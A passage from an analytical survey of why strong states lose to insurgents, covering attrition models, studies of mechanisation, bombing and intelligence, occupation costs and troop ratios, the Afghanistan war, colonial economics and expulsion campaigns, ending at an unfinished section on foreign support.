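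The model is a poor guide to a whole war because it leaves out recruitment, reinforcements and politics, and assumes that nobody leaves the fight until one side is wiped out. MacKay notes that even the simpler Lanchester models fit the records of real battles rather badly. *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements* extends the approach to small fights early in an insurgency. It acknowledges that its models can't predict how the insurgency will end, but suggests using them to check casualty claims. For example, an army that reports killing hundreds of guerrillas by shelling a wide forest would need much deadlier shells or much better information than it is likely to have.

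Deitchman concluded that regulars defending against guerrillas could win with the right weapons, tactics and group sizes, but that winning would be extremely difficult without the large numerical advantage that successful defenders had needed in recent wars.

### When the shells hit someone else

Deitchman's equations don't include civilians. If 5,000 civilians and 100 guerrillas share an area, random fire kills about 50 civilians for each guerrilla. Firing more shells doesn't change this ratio. Targeting a smaller area may improve it if fewer civilians live there.

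In the model Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman present in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (2009), intelligence guides some of the government's strikes, and the rest hit people at random. When civilians die, their relatives' reaction brings the insurgents recruits. Kress and Szechtman concluded that even under favourable assumptions, a government can't eradicate an insurgency by force alone and can at best hold it at a fixed level.

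A simplified version shows where the difficulty lies. Let *μ* be the share of deaths that come from accurate strikes, and let each civilian death bring the insurgents *θ* recruits. While insurgents are a tiny part of the population, nearly every random strike kills a civilian. For each death the army causes, the insurgents lose *μ* fighters and gain *θ*(1 − *μ*), so they grow if

*θ* > *μ*/(1 − *μ*)

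If 20 percent of strikes are accurate, the insurgency grows when every four civilian deaths bring in more than one recruit. If half are accurate, it grows only when each civilian death brings in more than one. The army's size does not affect these thresholds, because a larger army that fires more raises insurgent deaths and recruitment in the same proportion.

The insurgency does eventually stop growing, because random strikes hit more insurgents as their share of the population rises. With 20 percent accuracy and one recruit for every two civilian deaths, growth stops when a sixth of the population has joined. In this version, sufficiently good intelligence would eliminate the insurgents if it stayed good as their numbers fell. It might not, since a few insurgents lying low give informers little to report.

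The model's results depend on *θ*, whose value is assumed. If shelling frightens people out of joining, *θ* could be zero or even negative, and indiscriminate force would work. Evidence from actual wars has to settle whether shelling has this effect.

### Why machines might make armies blind

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, use the identification problem to explain why governments have become worse at beating insurgents. They compiled data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and at least 100 casualties on each side. Unlike Arreguín-Toft's list, theirs includes only wars in which the rebels fought mainly as guerrillas, and it doesn't require a minimum gap in power between the two sides. Great powers won 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. Other states won 80 percent before and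 33 percent after. These figures count draws as failures.

Nineteenth-century soldiers had to buy, requisition or steal their food where they fought, so they dealt with the inhabitants every day and learned who was feuding with whom and who might be willing to help. Most of them were infantry, which left plenty of men to hold villages. After 1917 armies came to rely on vehicles, whose fuel and spare parts had to come from home. More of their soldiers drove, repaired and guarded machines, and they lived on large bases. These armies could cover far more ground but knew less about any particular place.

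If this is right, armies with more vehicles should lose more often even within the modern period. Lyall and Wilson counted the soldiers per armoured vehicle in each government's army the year before each war, which avoids coding a strategy after learning who won. They sorted the armies into four groups. The least mechanised had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanised had between 11 and 108. In wars after 1917, the estimated probability of a government victory was about half lower for the most mechanised group than for the least, with a margin of error from 7 to 89 percent. The link held when they compared wars within the same decade. After 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, and other governments won 41 of 103.

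Two other results fit the information argument. Governments did worse where people in the war zone spoke more languages, while mountains made no detectable difference. The government's material power, as measured by the Correlates of War index, was associated with victory before 1918 but not afterwards.

Mechanisation is nevertheless a weak predictor. Alone, it removes about 2 percent of the baseline's error among wars since 1918. Adding foreign support for the rebels, foreign occupation and other factors raises this to 11 percent. This share is the standard R² for the type of model they used, and the same measure as for the forecasts of Arreguín-Toft's wars. Some of the estimated effects are also too uncertain to take literally. The move from living off the land to mechanised war is estimated to have cut the chance of victory by 89 percent, but the margin of error extends to 155 percent,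 which is impossible because a probability can't fall by more than 100 percent.

The measure covers the whole national army, including tanks that never left their garrisons in Europe, so it may partly reflect something else, such as whether a state expects to fight another large state. Governments send helicopters to wars that are already going badly, so the helicopter comparison would make helicopters look harmful even if they helped.

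The nineteenth century is the hardest part of the argument to check. Lyall and Wilson present armies that lived off the land as brutal but well informed. Yet the British camps in the South African War, one of their examples of a government victory, required very little knowledge of who had done what, as did Russia's felling of the Caucasian forests. Lyall and Wilson address another rival explanation, the end of colonial rule, by controlling for newly independent states, and the effect of mechanisation remains. But their controls can't show that armies before 1914 were selective in their violence.

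### Two American divisions in Iraq

Lyall and Wilson looked for the mechanism by comparing two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was the most heavily mechanised unit in the US Army, and the 101st Air Assault Division was one of the least.

| | 101st Division | 4th Division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
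| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Iraqis in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Patrols per day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The patrol figure for the 4th Division covers the 35,000-strong task force the division belonged to. Its area had more patrols relative to population than the 101st's, about five a day for every 100,000 residents compared with three or four. So if patrolling explains the difference, it must be because soldiers on foot talk to people, which one officer of the 101st said is impossible at 20 or 30 miles an hour.

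The 101st Airborne Division also set up a telephone line for anonymous tips and cultivated tribal leaders. Tips rose from none in May 2003 to about 150 a week in September and 370 a week in January, and by then the division could raid particular houses. The 4th Infantry Division, by contrast, arrested nearly 10,000 people during its tour. The Army's inspector general found that it was seizing whole villages because its soldiers couldn't tell who mattered. The 101st recorded about five attacks a day, while the 4th had the highest known attack rate of any American division in Iraq.

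The most persuasive evidence comes from the town of Sharqat, which a river split between the two divisions' areas. The 4th Division occasionally drove through the western half, while the 101st regularly patrolled the eastern half on foot. As insurgents and criminals became more active in the west, the mayor repeatedly asked the Americans to put the whole town under the 101st. The occupation authority refused, to avoid setting a precedent.

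Even so, the two areas were very different. The 4th Division's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and the home of many of his generals, while the 101st's had many Kurds, most of whom welcomed the Americans. Wilson had been the 101st's chief of plans, and much of the evidence comes from that division's records and a survey of 25 soldiers and marines. He and Lyall call the comparison suggestive. Mosul, the largest city in the 101st's area, stayed quiet only for a time. A smaller force replaced the division early in 2004, and insurgents overran the city's police stations that November.

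Officers in the 101st noticed that tips declined as the end of their tour approached, because Iraqis didn't want to be exposed when the division left. Mack argued that a strong side's freedom to leave weakens its resolve. That freedom may also weaken its intelligence from the first day, since every potential informer has to consider who will be in charge in five years.

In gathering its information, the 101st also lost soldiers at about twice the 4th Division's rate. An army can get better information by exposing its soldiers to more danger, but if Mack is right about dissent at home, the deaths reduce the time it has to use that information.

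### Does indiscriminate force backfire?

Most studies of the Vietnam War find that bombing hamlets helped the insurgents. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), by Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas, uses American ratings of who controlled each hamlet to compare bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, before and after the bombing. Control of the bombed hamlets shifted towards the insurgents, and the result held under several statistical methods. However, commanders may have bombed hamlets they already expected to lose, which could explain some of the shift.

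Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin avoid this problem in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018) by comparing hamlets that were almost equally secure but received different security grades. American planners fed answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a computer, which calculated a security score and rounded it to a grade. The grade influenced where the air force bombed, so a hamlet just below a rounding point would get more bombs than one just above it. Dell and Querubin estimate that going from no strikes to the average number raised the chance that a village had a communist guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38 percent. This is strong evidence, though it strictly applies only to hamlets near a rounding point.

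Dell and Querubin also compared villages on either side of the boundary between a region under the US Marines, who stationed platoons in villages, and one under the US Army, which used heavier firepower. Insurgents attacked more often on the Army's side, and people there had a worse opinion of the Americans. This evidence is weaker, because the two forces may have differed in other ways.

Evidence from Chechnya suggests that indiscriminate violence can instead reduce insurgent attacks. Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) pairs villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it didn't shell, and compares insurgent attacks before and after. Russian batteries often fired with little regard to what the villagers had done, partly to keep insurgents off balance, so the choice of village was close to random. Attacks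 from the shelled villages fell by 24 percent relative to the others.

The Vietnam studies measure political control and the presence of insurgent units, while Lyall's counts attacks over a few months. Attacks may have fallen because shelled insurgents moved elsewhere or villagers begged them to stop, without anyone becoming more loyal to Russia. The balance of force also differed, because the Vietnamese communists could protect, feed and organise people, whereas by then the Chechen rebels could offer villagers very little protection. Kalyvas had argued that indiscriminate violence backfires unless one side is so much stronger that civilians cannot turn to the other. That exception covers Chechnya and probably the Caucasus in the 1850s.

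This suggests that brutality does not always fail. It also limits the models above, because the number of recruits that each civilian death brings seems to depend on whether the rebels can look after them.

Lyall's later work on Chechnya supports the information argument more directly. *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010) compared house-to-house sweeps by Russian troops with sweeps by Chechens who had changed sides. Insurgent attacks after the Chechen sweeps were about 40 percent lower than after similar Russian ones. The Chechens weren't necessarily gentler, but they knew the families, so they could tell who was missing from a house and threaten the right relatives.

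Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter argued in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (2011) that people who benefit from a government's services have more reason to report insurgents. They compared violence across Iraqi districts with the money that American commanders spent on small local projects. From 2007, each extra dollar per resident was associated with about 1.6 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over half a year, or roughly $63,000 for each attack avoided. They found no such benefit before 2007.

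The timing matters because in 2007 the United States sent more troops and moved many of them from large bases into neighbourhoods. Spending may have worked only where soldiers were close enough to protect people who gave them information. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a rounding accident, because commanders chose where to spend and may have preferred districts that were already calming down. Berman and his colleagues tried to correct for this by accounting for earlier trends in violence. Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro found in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) that insurgent attacks in Iraq rose after American-led forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians, which is consistent with people responding to a killing by giving or withholding information.

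### Phones, drones and lists of suspects

Since 2022 armies have been able to watch people much more closely without relying on informers. Drones can follow a man for days, including to his home, and phones record where their owners go and whom they call. Software can combine this data and rank a population by how closely each person resembles known fighters. In Deitchman's terms, this surveillance raises *γ*.

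The ranking can flag more civilians than fighters, because civilians vastly outnumber fighters. Suppose that 30,000 of a territory's million adults are fighters, and that a program correctly flags 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of civilians. Its list has 27,000 fighters and 48,500 civilians, so nearly two-thirds of the names are wrong. For nine names in ten to be right, the program could flag at most about 3,000 civilians, or 0.3 percent of them. Few classifiers are likely to be that accurate when they are trained on patchy data about people who are trying to mislead them.

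The war in Gaza that began in October 2023 is the largest trial of these methods so far. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said a sample check had found that about 10 percent of the names were wrong, and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. They said the army preferred to bomb suspects at home, where they were easier to find, and at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter. The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

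Even a perfect list wouldn't make such strikes selective in Kalyvas's sense, because although the army may have chosen the man for what he did, his family and the people downstairs died because of where they lived. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with *+972* and the Hebrew outlet *Local Call*, reported that as of that May an Israeli military database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. If both figures are right, named fighters were about 17 percent of the dead. The true share of fighters is probably higher, since the army will have killed some it couldn't name. The army called the figures incorrect.

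Hamas seems to have recruited members about as fast as it lost them, at least for a time. In January 2025 Reuters reported, citing congressional sources on American intelligence, that the group had recruited between 10,000 and 15,000 members since the war began and had lost a similar number. Many of the recruits were young and untrained, so the group was weaker than its numbers suggested. But it still existed when a ceasefire began in October 2025, and its armed men were soon back on the streets, even though Israel had near-total command of the air over a small, flat and enclosed territory, conditions highly favourable to surveillance.

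Guerrillas can also adapt to surveillance. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, told its members to stop carrying mobile phones because Israel was tracking them, and issued pagers instead. But Israeli intelligence had sold Hezbollah the pagers with explosives inside, and in September 2024 thousands of them exploded. Hezbollah had identified its own people for Israel by giving them the devices. The pager explosions, and those of walkie-talkies the next day, killed dozens of people and wounded about 3,000, including children and medical workers. The operation was highly successful, but it is hard to repeat because Hezbollah now inspects its equipment.

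Cheap drones have also made regular soldiers easier to find and kill, which raises *ρ*. In Myanmar, rebel groups used commercial drones to bomb army outposts during an offensive that began in October 2023, and the army later built up its own drone force. In Deitchman's model, if better sensors raised *ρ* and *γ* by the same factor, both sides would die faster, but the guerrillas would need the same number of fighters to win.

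## The cost of occupying a country that does not comply

An army that can find and beat its enemy still has to achieve the purpose of the war. American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 and took Baghdad in three weeks. By 1 May, when President Bush announced that major combat was over, 139 Americans had died. By the end of 2011, when the troops left, nearly 4,500 had died. About 97 percent of the American deaths came after the defeat of Iraq's army, while the United States was trying to get Iraqis to live under a new government.

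### What force alone can achieve

Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) places a strong state's aims on a range. At one end are aims it can achieve by destroying or pushing aside whatever is in the way, as when a coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991. At the other are compliance aims, which require the defeated people or their government to keep cooperating, for example by obeying a new police force or sticking to a policy they dislike. Most wars fall somewhere in between. A government can count its enemy's tanks before a war, but it can't observe how much its enemy's people will put up with. Sullivan argues that strong states are more likely to underestimate the cost of victory when the outcome depends more on the enemy's resolve than on its strength.

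Suppose, using invented numbers, that beating the enemy's army costs 3, which the general staff can estimate well, and that winning the population's cooperation costs anything from 0 to 20, with every value equally likely. The strong side values its aim at 10 and gives up when its total costs reach that. If it only needs to beat the army, it always wins. If it also needs cooperation, it wins only when cooperation costs less than 7, which happens 35 percent of the time. Even if more military power reduced the cost of beating the army to zero, the success rate would rise only to 50 percent. A government that knew these odds would stay out, so the governments that go in are mostly those that have underestimated the cost of winning cooperation.

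Sullivan tested the theory on all 122 wars and interventions since 1945 in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker adversary, according to Live Science's *Study*. A later paper by Sullivan and Michael Koch compared the results of 126 such operations with their original political aims. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* reports that they found force worked almost every time when the aim was to overthrow a government or defend an ally from an imminent threat, but less than a third of the time when the aim was to impose a political outcome. The columnist may have rounded these figures, but the gap is still far bigger than the one between matched and mismatched strategies in Arreguín-Toft's data.

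Part of the difference may come from how researchers decide what a war was for. The 2003 invasion of Iraq succeeded if the aim was to remove Saddam Hussein, but its success is doubtful if the aim was a stable and friendly Iraq. Governments also add aims after an easy victory, so one war can start in the first group and end in the second. Sullivan's model gave the American war in Iraq, by then a fight against sectarian violence, about a 26 percent chance of success and a duration of ten years. American troops left after almost nine years, and some returned in 2014 to help the Iraqi government fight the Islamic State group.

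### Occupations since 1815

In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) identified 24 completed or long-running military occupations between 1815 and 2003 and judged each by whether it secured the occupier's interests long after it ended, at a reasonable cost. Seven were mostly successes, four were mixed and 13 were mostly failures.

He argues that occupations need time, but the longer they last, the more the occupied population resents them and the more the occupier's own public wants to leave. He found three conditions that could give an occupier more time: a population that wants help rebuilding, an outside threat that both sides fear, and a believable promise to leave. The table counts the occupations in his appendix.

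| Condition | Success | Mixed | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population wanted help | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Wanted it in part | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Did not want it | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared outside threat | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No threat | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Threat from inside the country | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Believable promise to leave | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly believable | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Not believable | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The presence of an outside threat almost perfectly separates the occupations that succeeded from those that didn't. Of the 17 without one, only the allied occupation of France after Napoleon succeeded. But all seven occupations with an outside threat began during or just after the Second World War, and the threat was usually the Soviet Union. Those countries had other things in common, such as the collapse of the old order and an occupier with exceptional resources, so the table isn't enough to conclude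 that the threat caused the successes.

Shared outside threats also complicate another of Edelstein's findings. Occupiers who tried to remake a country's politics and economy had at least mixed success in 9 of 17 cases, compared with 2 of 7 for those who wanted only security. He treats this as only suggestive evidence that ambitious occupations do better. But without the seven ambitious occupations that had a shared outside threat, the remaining ten had two mixed successes and no full ones, a worse record than the security-only occupations had.

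An occupier has trouble convincing people that it will leave. By one count, Britain declared nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907 that it would leave Egypt, and it left in 1954. A fixed deadline is no better, because if people believe it, the occupier's opponents can wait. Edelstein prefers handing over power in stages in return for cooperation, as the Allies did in Italy from 1943. Leaving early also has risks. The United States left Cuba in 1902 after four years but kept a right to return if there was disorder. That gave the losers of the 1905 elections a reason to cause it, and American troops were back in 1906.

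Edelstein already knew how each occupation had ended when he coded the conditions, and he acknowledges that success itself makes a population more trusting and willing to see the occupation as necessary. The cases still in progress in 2004 are therefore a fairer test. He expected occupations to fail where the threat came from inside the country, as in Afghanistan. He was also pessimistic about Bosnia, where NATO had sent troops in 1995. Bosnia did not go back to war in the next three decades, although foreign soldiers stayed. According to *Occupational Hazards*, the Cato Institute's announcement of his 2008 book, he extended the list to 26 cases and kept the central paradox, that success takes a large and long commitment, which itself provokes resistance.

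### Twenty soldiers for every thousand people

Military planners often estimate that an occupier or government needs 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Most trace the figure to Quinlivan (1995), *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*. He argued that the size of the force should grow with the population, and that the number of guerrillas matters little, because most of the force has to protect and control the population.

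He illustrated this with past operations. In Malaya in 1952, Britain and the local government had about 111,000 full-time soldiers and police for 5.5 million people, or 20 per 1,000. Northern Ireland had the same ratio for more than 25 years. India used 5.7 per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab, and the United States used 6.6 per 1,000 in the Dominican Republic in 1965. In the American zone of Germany after 1945, a police-type force of 2.2 per 1,000 was enough, slightly fewer than the number of police per 1,000 residents in the United States.

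Quinlivan called these cases suggestive rather than definitive and did not propose a rule of 20 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016), he based his conclusions on 13 cases. The US Army and Marine Corps nevertheless wrote in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual that 20 per 1,000 is often considered the minimum, while warning that any fixed ratio depends on the situation.

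Jeffrey Friedman tested the commonly recommended ratio of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants in a 2011 article in *Security Studies*, using 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. Governments with more troops per inhabitant in the area of fighting did somewhat better, but the improvement was gradual, with no jump at 20. Troop density was also a poor predictor of how any one campaign would end. Woodford's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2016) surveys several such studies and finds general agreement that more troops help.

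The Dupuy Institute compared the number of troops with the number of insurgents instead. In its 83 cases, governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. But a government may reach that ratio because the insurgency never attracted many people, in which case the ratio is partly a result of winning. The finding therefore does not necessarily contradict Quinlivan.

The number of troops an occupier needs depends heavily on how the population behaves. The United States began its occupation of Japan with 450,000 troops for about 72 million people, or about 6 per 1,000, and met almost no violence. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* reports that foreign armies trying to win people over needed fewer troops per inhabitant than those relying on coercion. Not every army has this choice, since winning people over is easier where they are already partly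 willing to cooperate.

Quinlivan also worked out what it takes to keep a force in place. Soldiers have to go home, so

months at home = months away × (share of the army at home ÷ share away)

An army that gives its soldiers twice as long at home as away, such as a year after each six-month tour, must be three times the size of the force it keeps abroad.

Afghanistan had about 29 million people in 2011, so the rule of 20 per 1,000 called for 580,000 soldiers and police. Keeping that many foreign troops there on Quinlivan's terms would have required about 1.7 million, more than everyone on active duty in the American armed forces. At the peak there were about 130,000 foreign troops and, on paper, about 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police, or about 15 per 1,000 people. In early 2004 there had been 23,000 foreign troops, or about one per 1,000. StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2003) put the ratio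 a few months earlier at about 0.5 per 1,000, compared with 6 per 1,000 in Iraq.

Helmand province is a better test of the rule than Afghanistan as a whole because foreign troops were concentrated there. In 2010 and 2011 it had about 20,000 American marines and nearly 10,000 British soldiers for roughly 900,000 people, or over 30 per 1,000, not counting Afghan forces. The Taliban lost control of most of the main towns, but they retook much of the province within two years of the foreign troops leaving in 2014. The high troop ratio worked only while the troops were there, which is a narrower success than the rule predicts.

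### Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

The United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 because the Taliban government would not hand over the leaders of al-Qaeda, who had organised the attacks of 11 September. A few hundred American special forces and CIA officers, working with Afghan militias and heavy air support, drove the Taliban from power in about two months. Twelve Americans died that year. By Sullivan's distinction, overthrowing the Taliban government was an aim that force could achieve.

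The aims then grew. In 2002 Bush compared the rebuilding of Afghanistan to the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after 1945. The Taliban, who could retreat to bases in Pakistan, came back in strength from about 2005. In 2009 President Obama formally narrowed the goal to defeating al-Qaeda, but his generals planned to protect the population and build up the Afghan state, a plan that needed Afghans to cooperate. The numbers below are approximate.

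| Years | American troops | American military deaths | What the troops were mainly for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001–2008 | Rose from 2,500 to 32,000 | 630 | Hunting al-Qaeda, then supporting a new state |
| 2009–2012 | Peaked at 100,000 | 1,540 | Pushing back the Taliban |
| 2013–2014 | Fell to 10,000 | 180 | Handing the fighting to Afghan forces |
| 2015–2021 | Between 14,000 and 2,500 | 100 | Keeping the government from falling, then leaving |

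American spending on the war in Afghanistan was about $20 billion a year at first, about $100 billion at its peak and about $45 billion in 2018. The U.S. Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction reported in August 2021 that the war had cost the Defense Department $837 billion and that the government had spent another $145 billion on reconstruction. Brown University's Costs of War project put the total at $2.3 trillion by including items such as interest on the borrowing and medical care for veterans. The war killed 1,144 troops from allied countries and at least 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police.

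The inspector general described the reconstruction of Afghanistan as twenty separate one-year efforts, because American staff rotated out before they had learned much about the country. The money itself also caused problems, because officials judged programmes by how much they spent, more arrived than a very poor economy could absorb, and much of it went to corrupt officials whom many Afghans already hated.

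In December 2009, Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan and that they would begin to come home in July 2011. The deadline was meant to reassure Americans and press the Afghan government to reform, but it also gave Afghan officials and villagers reason to think about who would be in charge after the Americans left.

Afghan President Ashraf Ghani said in January 2019 that 45,000 members of his security forces had died since he took office in September 2014. The United States lost fewer than 100 in the same period. American losses were too small to explain why the United States left, and the same is true of the later campaign against the Houthis. President Biden said in April 2021 that the United States had gone to war to stop attacks on itself, had done so, and could not keep waiting for ideal conditions to leave.

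The United States had agreed the withdrawal with the Taliban in February 2020, without including the Afghan government in the deal. American air strikes fell from more than 7,000 in 2019 to about 1,600 in 2020. The Taliban spent the following year arranging surrenders with local commanders and elders, and from May 2021 they captured one rural district after another. They took the first provincial capital on 6 August and Kabul on 15 August. Biden had said in July that the government had 300,000 well-equipped troops against about 75,000 Taliban, though an unknown number of those troops existed only on the payroll.

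In 2022 the US inspector general for Afghanistan named the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors as the most important immediate cause of the Afghan army's collapse. The United States had built an army that depended on air support and foreign mechanics, then removed both. The withdrawal explains the timing of the collapse better than it explains why units that still had ammunition went home. The historian Carter Malkasian, who had advised American commanders, argues in *The American War in Afghanistan* (2021) that the Taliban could present themselves as defenders of Islam against foreigners, and that government soldiers never had a cause they were as willing to die for. Jennifer Murtazashvili, in *The Collapse of Afghanistan* (2022), blames a constitution that gave the president control over local government, so that most Afghans had little say in how officials ran their districts.

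All three could be right, since an army can be badly designed, poorly motivated and loyal to an unpopular government. There is also a simpler explanation, which is that soldiers who expect their side to lose soon have good reason to make a deal now instead of holding their posts. Once the Americans were certain to leave, each surrender gave the remaining soldiers more reason to surrender too. The government had counted on the obedience of 300,000 people, and it lost most of that in about ten days without losing a large battle.

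### When empires paid for themselves

European empires once ruled far larger populations with far fewer soldiers. In the 1930s Britain kept about 60,000 of its own troops in India, which had some 350 million people. Paul MacDonald's 2013 article on the colonial origins of counterinsurgency failure, in *International Organization*, draws on this period to explain why governments now lose to insurgents more often. He argues that when colonial rule stopped being profitable and legitimate, governments lost the reasons and the local support that had made them willing and able to crush rebellions. He thinks governments fight no worse than before, so he rejects explanations based on strategy or on the make-up of armies, such as Lyall and Wilson's argument about mechanisation.

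His evidence comes partly from statistics on wars against insurgents and partly from the history of how empires governed and fought. The wider history of colonial finance supports his argument about profit. Élise Huillery found in *The Black Man's Burden* (2014) that French West Africa took only 0.29 percent of French public spending, because Africans paid for most of their own administration through taxes. India likewise paid for the army that held it. By 1945 this had reversed, and Britain owed India more than £1 billion for supplies and troops in the Second World War. In 1956 the French journalist Raymond Cartier told a large readership that colonies cost France more than they were worth, and pointed out that the Netherlands had prospered after losing Indonesia.

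Colonial rule also lost legitimacy. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared by 89 votes to none that all peoples had a right to self-determination, and the colonial powers abstained rather than vote against it. People in the colonies could now appeal to a principle that their rulers had publicly accepted.

Methods changed much less. Britain won after putting Boer families in camps around 1901, but France lost after moving some two million Algerians into supervised settlements in the late 1950s. These methods were similar, so something else presumably made the difference. Malaya fits this explanation too. It was the empire's best source of dollars, which gave Britain a reason to fight for twelve years, and Britain promised independence and granted it in 1957, before the fighting ended.

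Lyall and Wilson have a good reply. In their data, the record of lesser powers worsened at least as much as that of the great powers, even though most lesser powers had no overseas empire to lose. Mechanisation also remained linked to defeat within single decades, when the legitimacy of empire was about the same for everyone. MacDonald could answer that many of the later governments were new states that had inherited colonial borders and institutions, but Lyall and Wilson had already allowed for that.

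Arreguín-Toft could reply that falling profits from empire explain why a strong side gives up sooner, but not why the war lasts long enough for it to tire. MacDonald's account also fits colonial powers better than the United States in Vietnam or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, since neither expected to make money there. Lost profit and legitimacy probably explain much of the rush of colonial defeats after 1945, but they can't explain the whole decline, which was well under way before then and was not limited to colonies.

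To separate the explanations, a study would need to compare colonial and non-colonial wars from the same years, fought by armies with similar equipment. Few such pairs exist because most empires were ending by the time most armies had plenty of vehicles.

### Aims that need no cooperation

All these difficulties arise because the occupier needs things that only the defeated can give, such as taxes, information and consent. A stronger side that wants to expel or kill the population needs none of these, and it doesn't need to tell fighters from civilians because it treats them the same way.

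In 1944 the Soviet Union deported the Chechens, whose ancestors had fought Russia in the Murid War. Villagers had been told that the roughly 100,000 Soviet security troops in the area were there for exercises. In February the troops surrounded the settlements and, in about a week, loaded nearly 500,000 Chechens and Ingush onto trains to Central Asia. Armed resistance was negligible. At least a quarter of the deportees probably died in the next few years. In the western Caucasus, Russia had driven most of the Circassians into the Ottoman Empire in the 1860s. Several hundred thousand people died, and no comparable revolt followed there. After 1945, Poland, Czechoslovakia and other states expelled about 12 million Germans with almost no armed opposition.

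The victims in these cases had no army left to protect them, and they were often surprised or already defeated. Where people had somewhere to hide, expulsion was slower and more expensive. The United States fought the Seminoles in Florida from 1835 to 1842 to move them west of the Mississippi. About 1,500 American soldiers died, mostly of disease, and the government spent at least $30 million to remove some 4,000 people. A few hundred stayed in the swamps, and the army eventually stopped looking for them. Alexander Downes similarly argued in 2007 that indiscriminate violence can be effective against insurgents when their population and territory are small and they have little outside help.

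Extermination can also destroy what the strong side wanted. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, General Lothar von Trotha ordered in October 1904 that every Herero within the colony's borders be shot or driven into the desert. German troops and camps killed perhaps 65,000 of 80,000 Herero and 10,000 of 20,000 Nama. The campaign succeeded militarily, but settlers needed the Herero as workers, and the government in Berlin withdrew the order within about two months, partly for that reason. The survivors went into forced labour.

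An occupying army can fence off a mine and bring in its own miners, but it needs local cooperation to run a whole industrial economy. Germany took between a fifth and a half of French national income each year from 1940 to 1944. It managed this with few German police because French officials, factory owners and workers kept the country running. The threat of force was enough to keep them working while Germany looked likely to win, but resistance grew as its defeat came closer.

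People who know that surrender won't save them have no reason to surrender. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with plans to starve, expel or enslave most of the population. Some people in Ukraine and the Baltic states welcomed the invaders at first, but German policy drove many of them towards the partisans. Yet the killing rarely depended on the victims' cooperation. Germany and its helpers murdered about six million Jews, most of them within three years, and no uprising stopped it for long. In Warsaw in 1943, several hundred poorly armed fighters held out for almost a month before the Germans destroyed the ghetto.

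Nobody seems to have compiled a list of campaigns to destroy a people, with success rates like Sullivan's or Edelstein's. Any such list would probably overstate how often they succeed, because failed attempts left fewer records. But the best-known cases suggest that once a strong side has beaten the weak side's army and sealed its territory, the victims can rarely stop it on their own. It took the Red Army to end the German plans in the east.

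## Foreign support and safe havens

The Red Army's help was an extreme case. Most weak sides that get outside help receive money, weapons and training, or permission to keep bases across a border. Jeffrey Record, an American defence scholar, argued in *Beating Goliath* (2007) that weak sides rarely win without outside help. If he is right, some victories that seem to come from resolve or strategy were partly due to the support of a materially powerful foreign state.

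### What help from abroad changes

In the attrition model, a weak side that valued its aim at 40 and lost 5 a year gave up after 8 years, two years before the strong side. If a foreign patron replaces 2 of the 5, the weak side lasts more than 13 years and wins, although it values its aim no more than before. The model overstates the effect of aid because it treats all losses alike, and a patron can replace rifles more easily than the dead. China came close to replacing both for North Vietnam. At the peak in 1967, it had about 170,000 soldiers there operating anti-aircraft guns and repairing railways, which freed North Vietnamese men to fight in the South.

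A safe haven, or sanctuary, protects the people an insurgency most needs. By 1960 the French army had broken most rebel units inside Algeria, and an electrified fence along the Tunisian border kept out most fighters and weapons. But thousands of rebel troops were in Tunisia and Morocco, as were the rebels' leaders, who survived to negotiate independence. When France bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet in February 1958, killing about 70 people, the outcry led to American and British mediation and helped bring down the French government.

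Fighters with a refuge can also choose when to fight. This helps them if they return only when they can do damage with few losses of their own. A slower war isn't enough by itself, because it also reduces the strong side's losses. Suppose the weak side's yearly loss falls from 5 to 2.5, while the strong side's falls only from 1 to 0.7. The weak side then outlasts the strong side, 16 years to about 14.

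### Record's claim

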